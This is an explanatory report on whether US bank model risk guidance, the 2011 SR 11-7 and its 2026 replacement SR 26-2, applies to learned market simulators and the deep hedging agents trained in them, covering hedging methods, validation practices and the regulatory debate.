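# Bank model risk guidance as a precedent for validating learned market simulators and the agents trained in them

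## What is a learned market simulator, and how does it steer a trading or hedging agent?

A learned market simulator is a neural network trained on market data to generate what a market might do next, given its present state. It is a type of world model, a learned simulator of an environment that people can use to train or test a program, or that the program itself can use to plan. In finance, the program is an agent that takes the state of the market and its own holdings as input and returns trades. Researchers, some of them at banks, train such agents to hedge options or to trade for profit. A simulator can supply millions of practice runs in addition to the one history the market has produced.

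Since 2011, US bank supervisors have given banks guidance on how to test, document, limit and monitor the quantitative models they rely on. In April 2026, they replaced the original guidance with a shorter text. Whether the same practices would work for a learned simulator and an agent trained inside it depends a good deal on how the simulator and agent are built.

### Options, hedges and what is left over

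A call option on the S&P 500 pays its buyer the amount by which the index is above a set level, the strike, on a set date. A put pays the amount by which the index is below the strike. The seller collects a premium at the start and owes the payoff at the end. A bank desk that sells options to clients usually does not want to bet on the index, so it hedges by taking an offsetting position, for example in index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index later at a price agreed now.

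The classical method starts from delta, the change in the option's price when the index moves by one point. Suppose the index is at 5,000 and the desk has sold a one-month call with a strike of 5,000. At a volatility of 17.5% a year, the Black-Scholes formula, the standard pricing formula since 1973, gives a price of about 101 points and a delta of 0.51. The desk therefore buys 0.51 units of the index for each call sold. If the index gains 100 points by the next day, the call rises to about 157, so the desk loses 56 points on the call and earns 51 on the hedge. The remaining 5-point loss is the hedging error, the combined profit or loss on the option and its hedge.

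Trading more often would shrink that error, because the desk could keep up with delta as the index moves. But each trade has a cost, mostly the gap between the buying and selling prices. Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026), in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assumed a cost of 0.01% for trading the index. For the S&P 500 options used as hedges in their sample, half the gap averaged 1.05% of the option's price, with averages of 0.56% in 2019 and 1.94% in 2020.

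The desk also needs options as hedges because it is exposed to volatility, which futures cannot fully offset. If traders come to expect larger swings, the call in the example gains roughly 6 points for every percentage point of added volatility, even if the index doesn't move. This sensitivity is called vega. To hedge it, traders buy enough of another option, usually a longer-dated one, to match the vega of the option sold, and then set the futures position to cover the combined delta of the two options. The usual version on trading desks, which Colombi and colleagues call the practitioner hedge, takes both sensitivities from Black-Scholes at the volatility implied by market prices and ignores trading costs. Nobody has a simple formula for how much to trade in two instruments when every trade reduces risk but costs money, and trained agents might fill that gap.

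### From market data to simulated paths

The older kind of simulator is built from equations. In the Heston model, a common choice, volatility fluctuates randomly around a long-run level, and five parameters determine how the index and its volatility move. An analyst chooses the parameters that best reproduce observed option prices, and a computer then generates as many price paths as needed.

A learned simulator replaces such an equation with a neural network trained on historical data. Its builders cut the historical record into short stretches and train the network to turn random numbers and the recent state of the market into plausible continuations. The methods differ in how they define "plausible". In a generative adversarial network, a second network is trained to distinguish real stretches from generated ones, and training continues until it mostly fails. A diffusion model learns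 to remove noise that its builders have added to real samples, so that it can later start from pure noise and produce something that resembles market data. *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism* (2026) reviews earlier work on both kinds as scenario generators for hedging, along with extensions of the classical equations and simulations of many artificial traders.

A common way to sample a price path is one day at a time. The simulator takes today's state and a fresh draw of random numbers, outputs tomorrow's prices, and repeats the process from there until the end of the period. A different draw gives a different path. The simulator can generate any number of paths, but they add no evidence beyond the data it learned from, and ten years of daily data contain only about 2,500 observations of a single history.

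*Nonparametric Schrödinger Bridge Time Series Generator* (2026) tests how well generated paths can replace real ones in a case where the true model is known. It trains one hedging network on 10,000 paths from the Black-Scholes model and two more on paths from two versions of a learned generator, then runs all three on 10,000 fresh Black-Scholes paths. One of the two versions gave hedging results close to those from the true paths. This is encouraging for the method, but Black-Scholes is one of the easiest test cases, and with real prices there is no set of true paths to compare against.

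### Deep hedging, step by step

Deep hedging means training a neural network on simulated price paths to choose the hedging trades that minimise a measure of risk after costs. The name and the method come from Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, which appeared in the journal *Quantitative Finance* in 2019. One round of training goes like this:

1. The simulator produces a batch of paths for the index and the other hedging instruments. Buehler and colleagues used 256 paths at a time, each 30 trading days long.
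2. On every day of every path, the network receives the market information and its own current holdings, and returns the holdings for the next day. Its weights are random at first, so the early trades are nonsense.
3. At the end of each path the computer works out the final profit or loss:

   profit or loss = *p* − *Z* + Σ *δₖ*(*Sₖ₊₁* − *Sₖ*) − *C*

Here *p* is the premium received, *Z* the payoff owed to the client, *δₖ* the holding chosen on day *k*, *Sₖ* the price on that day, and *C* the total cost of trading.
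4. A risk measure turns the batch of outcomes into one number. A common choice is expected shortfall, the average result over, say, the worst 1% of cases.
5. The computer calculates how that number would change with each weight in the network, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and starts a new batch.

Choosing the risk measure in step 4 means deciding what the desk wants. Buehler and colleagues allow any convex risk measure, a rule that gives the least cash needed to make a position acceptable. That amount is never higher for a position that is better in every outcome, never penalises diversification, and falls by exactly the amount of any cash added. In their simulated Heston market, with the asset at 100, the model price of a 30-day call was 1.69. A seller who judged outcomes by the average of the worst half would have needed to charge 1.94, and one who looked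 only at the worst 1% would have needed to charge 3.49. The more cautious network also traded differently, with smaller extreme losses and a somewhat worse average result.

Without trading costs, the network came close to the hedge that theory prescribes for the Heston model, which suggests the method works. The learned hedge has an advantage when trading is expensive. Colombi and colleagues used a related technique that rewards the agent after each step. In one simulated test, they set the cost of trading options at 5% of the option price. The textbook delta-vega hedge lost an average of 0.70% of the initial asset price, while the agent, which had learned to trade less, lost 0.28%. The agent's results were only slightly more dispersed, with a standard deviation of 0.48% against 0.42%.

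### What the simulator leaves in the agent

Buehler and colleagues stress that their algorithm uses no information about the market model except the sampled paths. This is also a concern, because everything the agent learns about markets comes from those paths.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence that the training market shapes the agent, because it changed that market and kept nearly everything else the same. It trained one type of agent on replayed S&P 500 history from 1996 to 2017 and, separately, in simulated markets, then tested every version on prices from 2018 to 2023. The agent trained on history cut the average of the worst 5% of outcomes by 3.1% compared with delta hedging. The one trained with constant volatility did not beat delta hedging, and training with changing volatility recovered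 part of the gain. Training on history also produced an agent that left the desk positioned to gain from falling prices, most strongly after the index had already fallen, while training with constant volatility produced no such tilt. The tilt helped in volatile declines but cost 7 to 10% in rising markets. These results all come from one test period.

Colombi and colleagues found a similar imprint. They trained an agent on 360,000 Heston paths fitted to 2018 option prices and ran it on S&P 500 data from 2019 to 2022. For each option sold, it held an average of 0.77 units of the hedging option, compared with 0.70 for the practitioner hedge. On simulated paths the figures were 0.76 and 0.70, and the Heston model's own hedge would have held 0.96. So the agent carried what it had learned about volatility in the simulator into the real market almost unchanged. Its results on the real data had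 a standard deviation of 0.48% of the index level, against 0.56% for the practitioner hedge, but most of that advantage came from 2020, and the agent did worse in calm 2021. The sample has only 15 independent time windows, too few to rank the strategies with confidence. The difference in holdings is better supported because it appears in every year.

Both studies used classical simulators. The mechanism is the same when the simulator is a neural network, but there is no longer a short equation to show where an agent's behavior came from.

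### Training, planning, testing, and whether prices react

Deep hedging uses the simulator only before the agent makes its first real trade. A desk can also use a simulator for planning, running it at every decision. Colombi and colleagues describe an example by Cont and Vuletić (2025), who generate joint scenarios for the index and its options on each date and compute the hedge that minimises risk across them, without a trained agent. A third use is testing how a finished agent behaves in simulated markets. If the test paths come from the same simulator as the training paths, good results show that training succeeded but provide little information about the market.

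Most of these simulators generate prices that do not depend on the agent's trades. Fathi and Hientzsch (2023), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents*, call this a common assumption and adopt it. It is probably harmless for a modest hedge in S&P 500 futures, but it matters for a large options position in a panic. Buehler and colleagues show how to relax it by having each purchase shift the starting price for the next day's move in proportion to the purchase's size. They add that the hard part is modelling how trading one instrument affects the prices of the others. A learned simulator that responds to orders would be a world model in the full sense. Merchant, Guthrie and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Financial World Modeling*, are working towards one with a dataset of nearly a trillion observations of US shares. So far they have built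 and compared ways of representing the state of the market, leaving dynamics that depend on actions for later.

### Hedging agents, trading agents and language models

A hedging agent tries to reduce the risk of a position someone else has taken, while a trading agent has no such position and seeks profit. A hedging agent can easily learn to trade by accident. If prices in the simulator drift upwards on average, buying the index improves the score whether or not the desk has sold an option, so an agent trained there will learn to buy it, even if the drift is only a simulator error. Colombi and colleagues avoided this by training on paths without drift, so the agent could improve only by cutting variance and costs. A system's label is not a reliable guide to which kind of agent it is. Lucius, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning*, reward their agent with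 the return on its own index position minus costs, which effectively makes it a trading agent.

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes agents built on language models that repeatedly read news, prices and charts, retrieve notes on earlier trades, reason in text, place an order and store the outcome. Much of their ability comes from general training on text. Their behaviour can shift from week to week as their memory changes, whereas a deep hedging network normally keeps the same rule until someone retrains it. Language-model agents are also tested less strictly. Researchers had evaluated the trades of 80 systems in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or live, and only 47 of those systems came with explicit transaction costs.

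### Model risk, and who uses these agents

Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. A simulator that produces too few market crashes is wrong. A desk misuses a sound model if it applies an agent trained on S&P 500 options to options on single shares, which cost more to trade. An agent trained in a simulator is a second model, and it inherits the simulator's errors even if its own code is correct. Fathi and Hientzsch, who worked in model risk at Wells Fargo and wrote in their own names, report that traders and quantitative analysts raise model risk as one of their main worries about such agents.

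It is hard to establish how many banks use agents trained in learned market simulators, but interest inside banks is well documented. *Deep Hedging* lists J.P. Morgan addresses for two of its authors, and *Deep Bellman Hedging* (2022) cites a US patent filing by Buehler and two co-authors on optimising a hedging strategy. Fathi and Hientzsch wrote in 2023 that several banks had started to apply the new methods, but they took this from another article. The 2025 and 2026 studies by Lucius, Chen, Colombi and their colleagues all run agents on past prices.

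The larger figure in PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) refers to digital assistants for staff, not trading or hedging agents. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise scepticism about claims that banks have adopted AI agents, because the term has no clear definition. None of these sources documents a deep hedging agent trading a bank's own positions. Banks have little reason to publish how they hedge, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence about whether they use such agents.

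### A desk and its agent

In a hypothetical example, a desk at a US bank has sold S&P 500 options to clients and hedges them with index futures and listed options. An agent trained by deep hedging chooses the hedging trades. The bank trained it in a learned market simulator fitted to daily data from 2010 to 2019. Each afternoon the agent receives the index level, the option prices, the time left to expiry and the desk's current holdings, and returns the futures and options to hold overnight. It was trained to minimize the expected shortfall of the final result after costs. Its trades did not affect prices in the simulator.

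That simulator was trained on a decade in which the market mostly rose, with several sharp declines but none as fast and deep as that of February and March 2020. In the data of Colombi and colleagues, the results of a plain delta hedge had a standard deviation of 0.38% of the index level in 2019 and 2.18% in 2020. If the bank had started using the agent in January 2020, the agent would have been trading within weeks in conditions absent from its training data.

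## What did US supervisors ask of banks, and what is left after the 2026 revision?

In January 2020, the bank in that example would have planned its checks around the supervisors' 2011 guidance. Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks.

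The OCC and the Federal Reserve developed the 2011 guidance together, and the FDIC adopted it in June 2017 with technical changes, according to the OCC's bulletin announcing the revision, *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 all three agencies withdrew the guidance and issued a replacement. Bankers usually call the old text SR 11-7 and the new one SR 26-2, after their Federal Reserve numbers.

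### Guidance and rules

A regulation binds banks, and an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before adopting one. An agency can issue guidance without those steps. Guidance describes what the agency regards as good practice, and a bank does not break the law merely by doing something else. But bank managers have an obvious reason to follow it, because the same agency sends the examiners who judge whether a bank is run safely. At the largest banks, the Federal Reserve has examiners working full-time.

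In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect. GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concluded that it was. The Federal Reserve had replied that its supervisory letters bind no institution. GAO did not dispute this, but found that the act also covers non-binding statements and that the guidance had a substantial impact on how banks run their core business. The Federal Reserve had never sent the guidance to Congress, and opponents later used this against it. FindKnowDo's *House Republicans Urge Rescission of Four Banking Guidance Documents* quotes a letter to the three agencies in which House Republicans call the guidance improperly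 issued as well as bad policy.

### What the supervisors wanted in 2011

Supervisors had written about models before the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Its cover letter cites an OCC bulletin from May 2000 that focused on validation, which means checking that a model performs as expected for its intended use and finding its limits. By 2011 banks were using models to approve loans, value positions and decide how much capital to hold, partly because the capital rules encouraged it. The supervisors now wanted banks to manage a model throughout its life, including how staff used it and who could get it changed. They cited experience "over the past several years", a period that included the 2008 financial crisis, though they did not name the crisis.

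*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into estimates. Its main defence against model risk is effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who are competent enough to find a model's faults, independent enough to want to find them, and influential enough to get the model changed. The full text is easiest to read in the FDIC's 18-page copy from 2017.

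The Black-Scholes formula the desk used to calculate its delta is a model in this sense, and a bank following the guidance would have handled it roughly as follows.

Its developers would write down what the formula is for, justify the theory and the data, and test it. The tests should include unusual conditions and extreme inputs, to find where the model stops working. For the option formula, they might test what happens to the hedge if volatility jumps from 17.5% to 80% within a few weeks. Traders who use the formula may notice faults that its developers missed, but the supervisors warned against relying on traders to find them, because people are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

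Supervisors also warned that picking an extreme point on a modelled distribution may not be conservative if the distribution itself is wrong. For example, a desk that sets its reserves by the worst 1% of simulated outcomes may reserve too little if the simulator understates large losses.

### Validation in three parts

Under the 2011 guidance, validation has three core elements. The first is an evaluation of conceptual soundness, in which validators check whether the model's theory, assumptions and data suit its intended use. For example, Black-Scholes falsely assumes constant volatility, so a validator would ask how much worse that makes a one-month hedge. Sensitivity analysis gives part of the answer. The validator changes the inputs slightly, one at a time and then several together, and looks for outputs that move more than they should.

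Ongoing monitoring, the second element, starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data feeds are accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also benchmark the model, which means comparing it with alternatives. For example, a bank might check its quick daily option prices against a fuller model that is too slow to run every day. Staff also record overrides, cases where a trader ignores or changes the model's output. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

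Supervisors also asked for outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. Back-testing is the strict form, and it uses a period that wasn't used to develop the model. The supervisors' example is value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. If that share is 1%, a bank should see two or three such losses in 250 trading days. Ten would suggest that the model understates risk. Three in the same week would also be worrying, even if the yearly count looked right, because they would suggest that the model adapts too slowly when markets change. The supervisors added that a good fit to data held back during development is useful but does not replace back-testing.

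### Governance

The rest of the 2011 text covers who is responsible for what. The board of directors sets how much model risk the bank will tolerate, and the board or its delegates review the policies every year. Each model has an owner, normally in the business that uses it, who answers for its performance. Separate control staff manage validation and have the authority to restrict a model's use. The bank keeps an inventory of all its models. Internal audit checks whether all of this is done, including whether the inventory is complete and whether the validators have the skill and standing to do their job.

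The supervisors wrote that banks should tailor this heavy structure to their size, activities and the complexity of their models, so not every bank had to apply it in full. Even in the yearly review of each model, which came to be seen as a burden, a bank could simply confirm that its earlier validation work was still valid.

### The two texts side by side

The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is 12 widely spaced pages long. In 2011 the supervisors wrote in nearly every paragraph that banks "should" do something, whereas in 2026 they mostly describe what "sound practice" involves. The table compares the two texts on nine points.

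| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of validators | Generally, people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the verdict. Developers may do some of the work if an independent party reviews it and adds checks. | Reviewers need enough independence to stay objective. The quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the bank's organisational structure. | Softened |
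| Validation before first use | Rigour in line with the risk. If validation is not feasible, the bank tells users and senior management and adds other controls. Temporary exceptions are subject to controls such as deadlines. | Validation "generally occurs" before first use. An urgent business need may justify going ahead, with warnings about limitations and appropriate controls. | Softened; deadlines dropped |
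| Yearly review | At least once a year for every model. Full validation at some fixed interval is good practice. | Timing and frequency vary with the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and the data. | Dropped |
| Extreme inputs | Developers and validators try extreme values to find the boundaries within which the model works. | Testing may use data from outside the development sample or period, or compare alternative assumptions. No mention of extreme inputs. | Dropped |
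| Limits on use | Control staff should have authority to restrict a model's use and should monitor any limits. | Limits appear as one possible control when a bank uses a model before validation is complete. Reviewers need the standing to bring about change. | Limits kept as an example; explicit power dropped |
| Failed models | With significant deficiencies, no use or only very constrained use until the bank resolves them. Rejection if the faults are too severe to fix within the model's framework. | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted. | Remedies softened; rejection dropped |
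| Inventory | A firm-wide record of models in use, in development or recently retired. Suggested contents include purpose, products, restrictions, inputs, outputs, responsible staff, validation dates and how long the model should remain valid. | Enough information on models in use or in development to understand their risks, singly and together. The agencies call keeping one "common industry practice". | Softened; list of contents dropped |
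| Vendor models | Same principles as for in-house models. The bank obtains design evidence and test results from the vendor, validates its own use, and plans for losing the vendor. | Same principles. The bank validates the product, seeks to understand its design, data and performance, and monitors it. | Principle kept; vendor's evidence and contingency plan dropped |
| Aggregate risk | The bank considers dependencies among models and their shared data, assumptions and methods. Senior management reports on aggregate risk to the board. | Almost the same wording on dependencies and shared data, assumptions and methods. No report to the board. | Kept, except for the report |

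The 2026 revision keeps nearly all of the principles. The agencies mostly removed things an auditor could check against a record, such as whether a review took place this year or whether the inventory lists a model's restrictions. The revision also no longer mentions the board of directors or senior management. It covers internal audit only for "cases where" a bank makes it part of managing model risk, while the 2011 text gave internal audit a long list of duties.

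The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. In 2011 the supervisors had singled out spreadsheets and other user-built tools as particularly prone to model risk. The new text also excludes generative and agentic AI, though how far that exclusion extends is a separate question.

Two passages in the 2026 revision are improvements for anyone working with neural networks. The first explains how to decide which models deserve the most attention. A model's materiality depends on its exposure (how much business depends on its output) and its purpose. Managing the bank's own financial risks generally counts as an important purpose. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to track performance and watch for changes that would make it material. The second passage concerns conceptual soundness.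 The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theory may be impractical in some cases, and that validators may do better with benchmarking or with interpretability measures (ways of finding out what drives a model's output). The 2011 text expected published research to generally support a model's theory and design, which suits a pricing formula better than a network with a million weights.

### What "no supervisory criticism" means

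In the 2026 text, the agencies say that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 text has no such statement. A bank receives supervisory criticism when examiners find a practice deficient, usually as a written finding that management then has to address. Supervisors have ordinarily used it to get banks to make changes because it does not require a court or a fine.

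A footnote to the sentence adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". So an examiner cannot criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance on validation, but can object if the bank's handling of its models puts it in danger. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the letter announcing the change, is worded slightly differently and says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. That is probably the best short reading of the sentence and the footnote together.

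The effect of the reservation depends on what examiners treat as unsafe, and two of the agencies have since made that harder to establish. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the aim as moving attention away from concerns about process and documentation. A missing validation report is such a concern, so if a hedging model has never had an independent review but has made no large losses, an OCC or FDIC examiner would presumably have to show that it exposes the bank to a material loss. For a large options book that may be possible before anything goes wrong, but it is harder than pointing to a missing report. The Federal Reserve is not a party to these standards.

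The agencies also expect the 2026 guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. The Federal Reserve had applied the 2011 text to every institution it supervised, in proportion to size and complexity, and the FDIC's 2017 version generally exempted banks below $1 billion. The new threshold frees many community banks, but it makes little difference to hedging agents because a bank with a sizeable options desk is likely to be above it. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex or its activities go beyond traditional community banking.

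### The argument over the revision

The agencies gave fairly general reasons for the revision. They cited fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, along with advances in modelling, and said they wanted practices to match each bank's risks. In a news release, the OCC (2026) described the change as part of a wider effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". The OCC had begun that effort in 2025 with a bulletin telling community banks that the existing guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

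The industry's complaint was largely about how supervisors and banks had applied the old text. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks had invested heavily in validation cycles and documentation, and feedback indicated that the guidance was applied more strictly than its drafters intended, especially at community banks. This is plausible, since the 2011 text is full of reminders to tailor the work to the bank. The agencies could therefore have tried to fix the problem by instructing examiners, as the OCC started to do in 2025, without removing details from the guidance.

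Other objections concerned AI. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, argued that the guidance did not suit AI models whose output can vary for the same input, PYMNTS reported. More broadly, the institute argued that outdated frameworks delay tools for detecting fraud and managing risk, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the revision, saying that the old guidance predated generative AI and created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026).

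Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reports that some senior model risk executives at banks opposed the institute's call for repeal because they wanted consistent supervision and audit. These executives are well placed to know what the guidance achieved in practice, but they also have a stake in it, because it helped their departments secure budgets and gave traders a reason to listen to them. *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*, which Risk.net published after the repeal, quotes one executive as saying that "nobody knows what to do", but also says that banks welcomed the chance to decide which model reviews to put first.

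Critics of the new text say that it leaves too much to management. The hosts of Compliance Podcast Network's *Compliance into the Weeds* find it abstract and expect compliance and audit staff to have less leverage when they ask for prudent controls. They also fear more arbitrary enforcement, since a supervisor with fewer staff and no detailed standard has to improvise. Comparing the two texts supports their point about leverage. A validator who wanted to stop a profitable model could once cite supervisory guidance that control staff should have the power to restrict it, but can now cite only a general phrase about "standing and influence". The hosts also describe a cut from 109 pages to 12, but the old guidance itself was only 18 pages long in the FDIC's copy. Most of the difference probably comes from a booklet on model risk that the OCC also withdrew from its examiners' handbook.

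Another criticism is that the agencies updated the guidance but left out the newest technology. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) objects that the agencies promised a request for information on AI but gave no date for it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that bankers will have to sort out many of the problems themselves. The OCC has since filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, which it expects to revise (OCC, 2026).

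Neither side can easily settle whether the old regime was worth its cost. Banks can add up what they spend on validation, but their accounts don't show the losses they avoided because a validator rejected a model.

### Which text makes the better precedent

The 2011 guidance is more useful than the 2026 revision for working out how to check a learned market simulator. The hard questions include where the simulator stops being reliable, who may switch the agent off, and what happens if it fails a test. The 2011 text contains specific guidance on each, while the 2026 text often contains only a principle. The rescission of the 2011 guidance is a weak reason not to borrow from it. The agencies cited burden, flexibility and advances in modelling, and did not say that testing extreme inputs or giving control staff the power to restrict a model had proved to be a mistake.

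The 2026 guidance is still needed because it explains materiality and models without a clear underlying theory better than the 2011 guidance does, and both matter for neural networks. It is also the only one of the two that describes a US bank's current position with its supervisors. A bank can keep every practice from 2011 if its managers think them worthwhile, but an examiner who wants to insist on one must now cite a broken law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

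## Does the guidance cover a learned simulator and the agent trained in it?

Both texts apply only to models as the supervisors define them, so the bank in the example first has to decide whether its simulator and its agent are models. In January 2020 it could easily have decided that both were. The decision became harder in April 2026, when the agencies left generative AI and agentic AI out of the revised guidance without defining either term.

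### The two definitions

The 2011 guidance defines a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A model has one component that takes in data and assumptions, one that processes them, and one that reports the results in a form the business can use. The inputs can be judgements as long as the output is quantitative. The supervisors added in a footnote to the FDIC's copy that banks should also keep rigorous controls on more qualitative approaches outside the definition, so a desk gained little by arguing that its tool was not a model.

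In 2026, the agencies limited the definition of a model to complex methods and dropped "mathematical" from its list of theories. The definition excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It still describes a model's output as a quantitative estimate.

Footnote 3 of the Federal Reserve's text excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The principles still apply to traditional statistical and quantitative models and to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models". The guidance therefore clearly covers a network that estimates whether a borrower will default and clearly excludes a chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers the simulator and the hedging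 agent.

### Is the simulator generative AI?

In machine learning, a generative model learns the distribution of its training data and draws new samples from it. The adversarial networks and diffusion models that researchers use to simulate markets are standard examples, and the same methods produce synthetic photographs. The simulator is generative in this technical sense, so footnote 3 excludes it.

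That reading has a result the agencies probably did not intend. The Heston model also draws new price paths from a distribution, and it is plainly a traditional quantitative model. If the bank replaced Heston's five parameters with a network of a million weights and used the paths for the same purpose, the guidance would no longer cover its simulator, even though the simulator would be harder to inspect.

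An essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) by Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as acting Comptroller until February 2025, gives some idea of what bank supervisors mean by generative AI. Hsu lists five properties that set it apart from earlier technology, including ordinary machine learning: it takes instructions in everyday language, runs on networks that are hard to interpret, behaves in ways nobody programmed, can carry out tasks, and makes banks dependent on outside suppliers. The simulator is certainly hard to interpret, but its inputs and outputs are prices, not everyday language, and a bank can build one without an outside supplier. This evidence is indirect, because Hsu wrote before the revision and was not interpreting the footnote.

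Ten days after the revision, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision explained it in a speech, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (Bowman, 2026). Bowman said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that the new text "applies narrowly to traditional models and basic AI applications". The AI discussed in the speech is mostly vendor tools and Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds weaknesses in computer security, which suggests that the agencies were not thinking of market simulators when they wrote the exclusion. But the word "narrowly" suggests that the guidance does not cover such simulators, since few people would describe a diffusion model of the S&P 500 as basic.

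Thousands of simulated paths together give estimates, for example of the chance that the index falls 10% in a month, so the objection that a single path is a random draw and estimates nothing is weak. The 2011 text lists valuing positions, measuring risk and stress testing among the uses of models, and simulated paths can serve all three.

### Is the agent agentic?

The agent's output is also a number, such as 0.77 units of the hedging option for each option sold. The bank can treat it as an estimate of the holding that minimises expected shortfall, much as it treats the 0.51 from Black-Scholes as an estimate of delta. But the number may also be an order to trade. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, argues that agents produce actions, and that checking an estimate's accuracy does not establish whether an action is "authorized, reversible and bounded".

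Whether the agent only calculates or also trades depends on how the bank connects it to the market. If its proposed holdings appear on a trader's screen each afternoon and the trader decides what to do, the network works much like a delta calculator. If the same numbers go straight to an order system, the network is trading, and market access rules may also apply. Because the network's weights are identical in both cases, a definition based on the network alone cannot distinguish them, but one based on "agentic" behaviour might.

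The word "agent" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. Deep hedging can also be described in the vocabulary of stochastic control, the mathematics of steering a random process. Godin (2026), in *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?*, answers colleagues who say that deep hedging is not reinforcement learning and would call it a neural-network method for stochastic control. They point out that the network gets feedback only at the end of each path, and that the method has no value function, which would estimate how good each situation is, and no explicit mechanism for trying out unfamiliar actions.

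Godin accepts these facts but rejects the conclusion. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook defines reinforcement learning by the problem of how an agent can learn through interaction to reach a goal, and the book includes methods that learn from whole episodes without a value function. Deep hedging needs no deliberate exploration because the computer can calculate directly how each simulated result would change with slightly different trades. Godin also notes that other researchers have applied a value-based method to essentially the same hedging problem, so the critics' test would count that method as reinforcement learning but exclude deep hedging.

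The argument is convincing as a matter of terminology, but it is not about bank supervision. Both sides agree on what the program does. The desk's risk is the same however the bank describes the program, but filing it as a reinforcement learning agent raises the question of whether it is agentic AI, while filing it as a numerical method for stochastic control presents it as a traditional quantitative model.

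### What each reading means for the bank

The best argument for covering both the simulator and the agent is that each does a job banks already do with models. The simulator replaces the Heston model, and the agent replaces a Black-Scholes hedge. Both help manage the bank's own financial risk, a purpose the agencies generally treat as riskier than others. On this reading, the bank would validate each one and consider how errors in one affect the other.

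If only the simulator counts as a model, because it produces estimates while the agent acts, validators check the simulated paths but not the agent's trades. They might approve the simulator for measuring risk without asking whether an agent trained in it would trade sensibly. Under the 2026 guidance, sound practice involves considering further analysis of the new use when a bank extends a model beyond its original application. This offers some protection, because training an agent in a simulator built for risk reports would be such an extension.

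A literal reader could reach the opposite result, that the guidance excludes the simulator as generative but covers the agent. The agent is a fixed function that returns the same holdings for the same inputs, and it does not plan tasks or call other software. In practice, validating the agent would still involve assessing the simulator, because the agencies include data selection and key assumptions in the assessment of conceptual soundness, and the agent's training data consists of the simulator's paths.

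Finally, a bank could read both adjectives as broadly as possible and exclude both systems from the guidance. It would still have to choose controls under its own governance practices, and examiners could still act on an unsafe or unsound practice. But management would decide who reviews the systems, and it might choose an AI committee that was set up to approve chatbots and has no members with experience hedging options.

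The most sensible reading is that the guidance covers both the simulator and the agent, as long as the agent's weights stay fixed and a trader approves its trades. The wording does not settle whether the guidance covers an agent that places its own orders. A language-model agent of the kind Xia and colleagues surveyed is outside the guidance on any ordinary reading, because it is both generative and agentic.

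The classification has less legal weight than it would have had in 2011, because departing from the guidance no longer brings criticism by itself. But it can still determine which of the bank's policies applies and whose approval the desk needs, so a desk that is in a hurry has a reason to prefer the classification with the lighter review.

The agencies could clear this up. The OCC wrote in its April bulletin that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk management "in the near future", covering in particular banks' use of generative and agentic AI. There was still no published timeline in August, according to another vendor's post, CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026.

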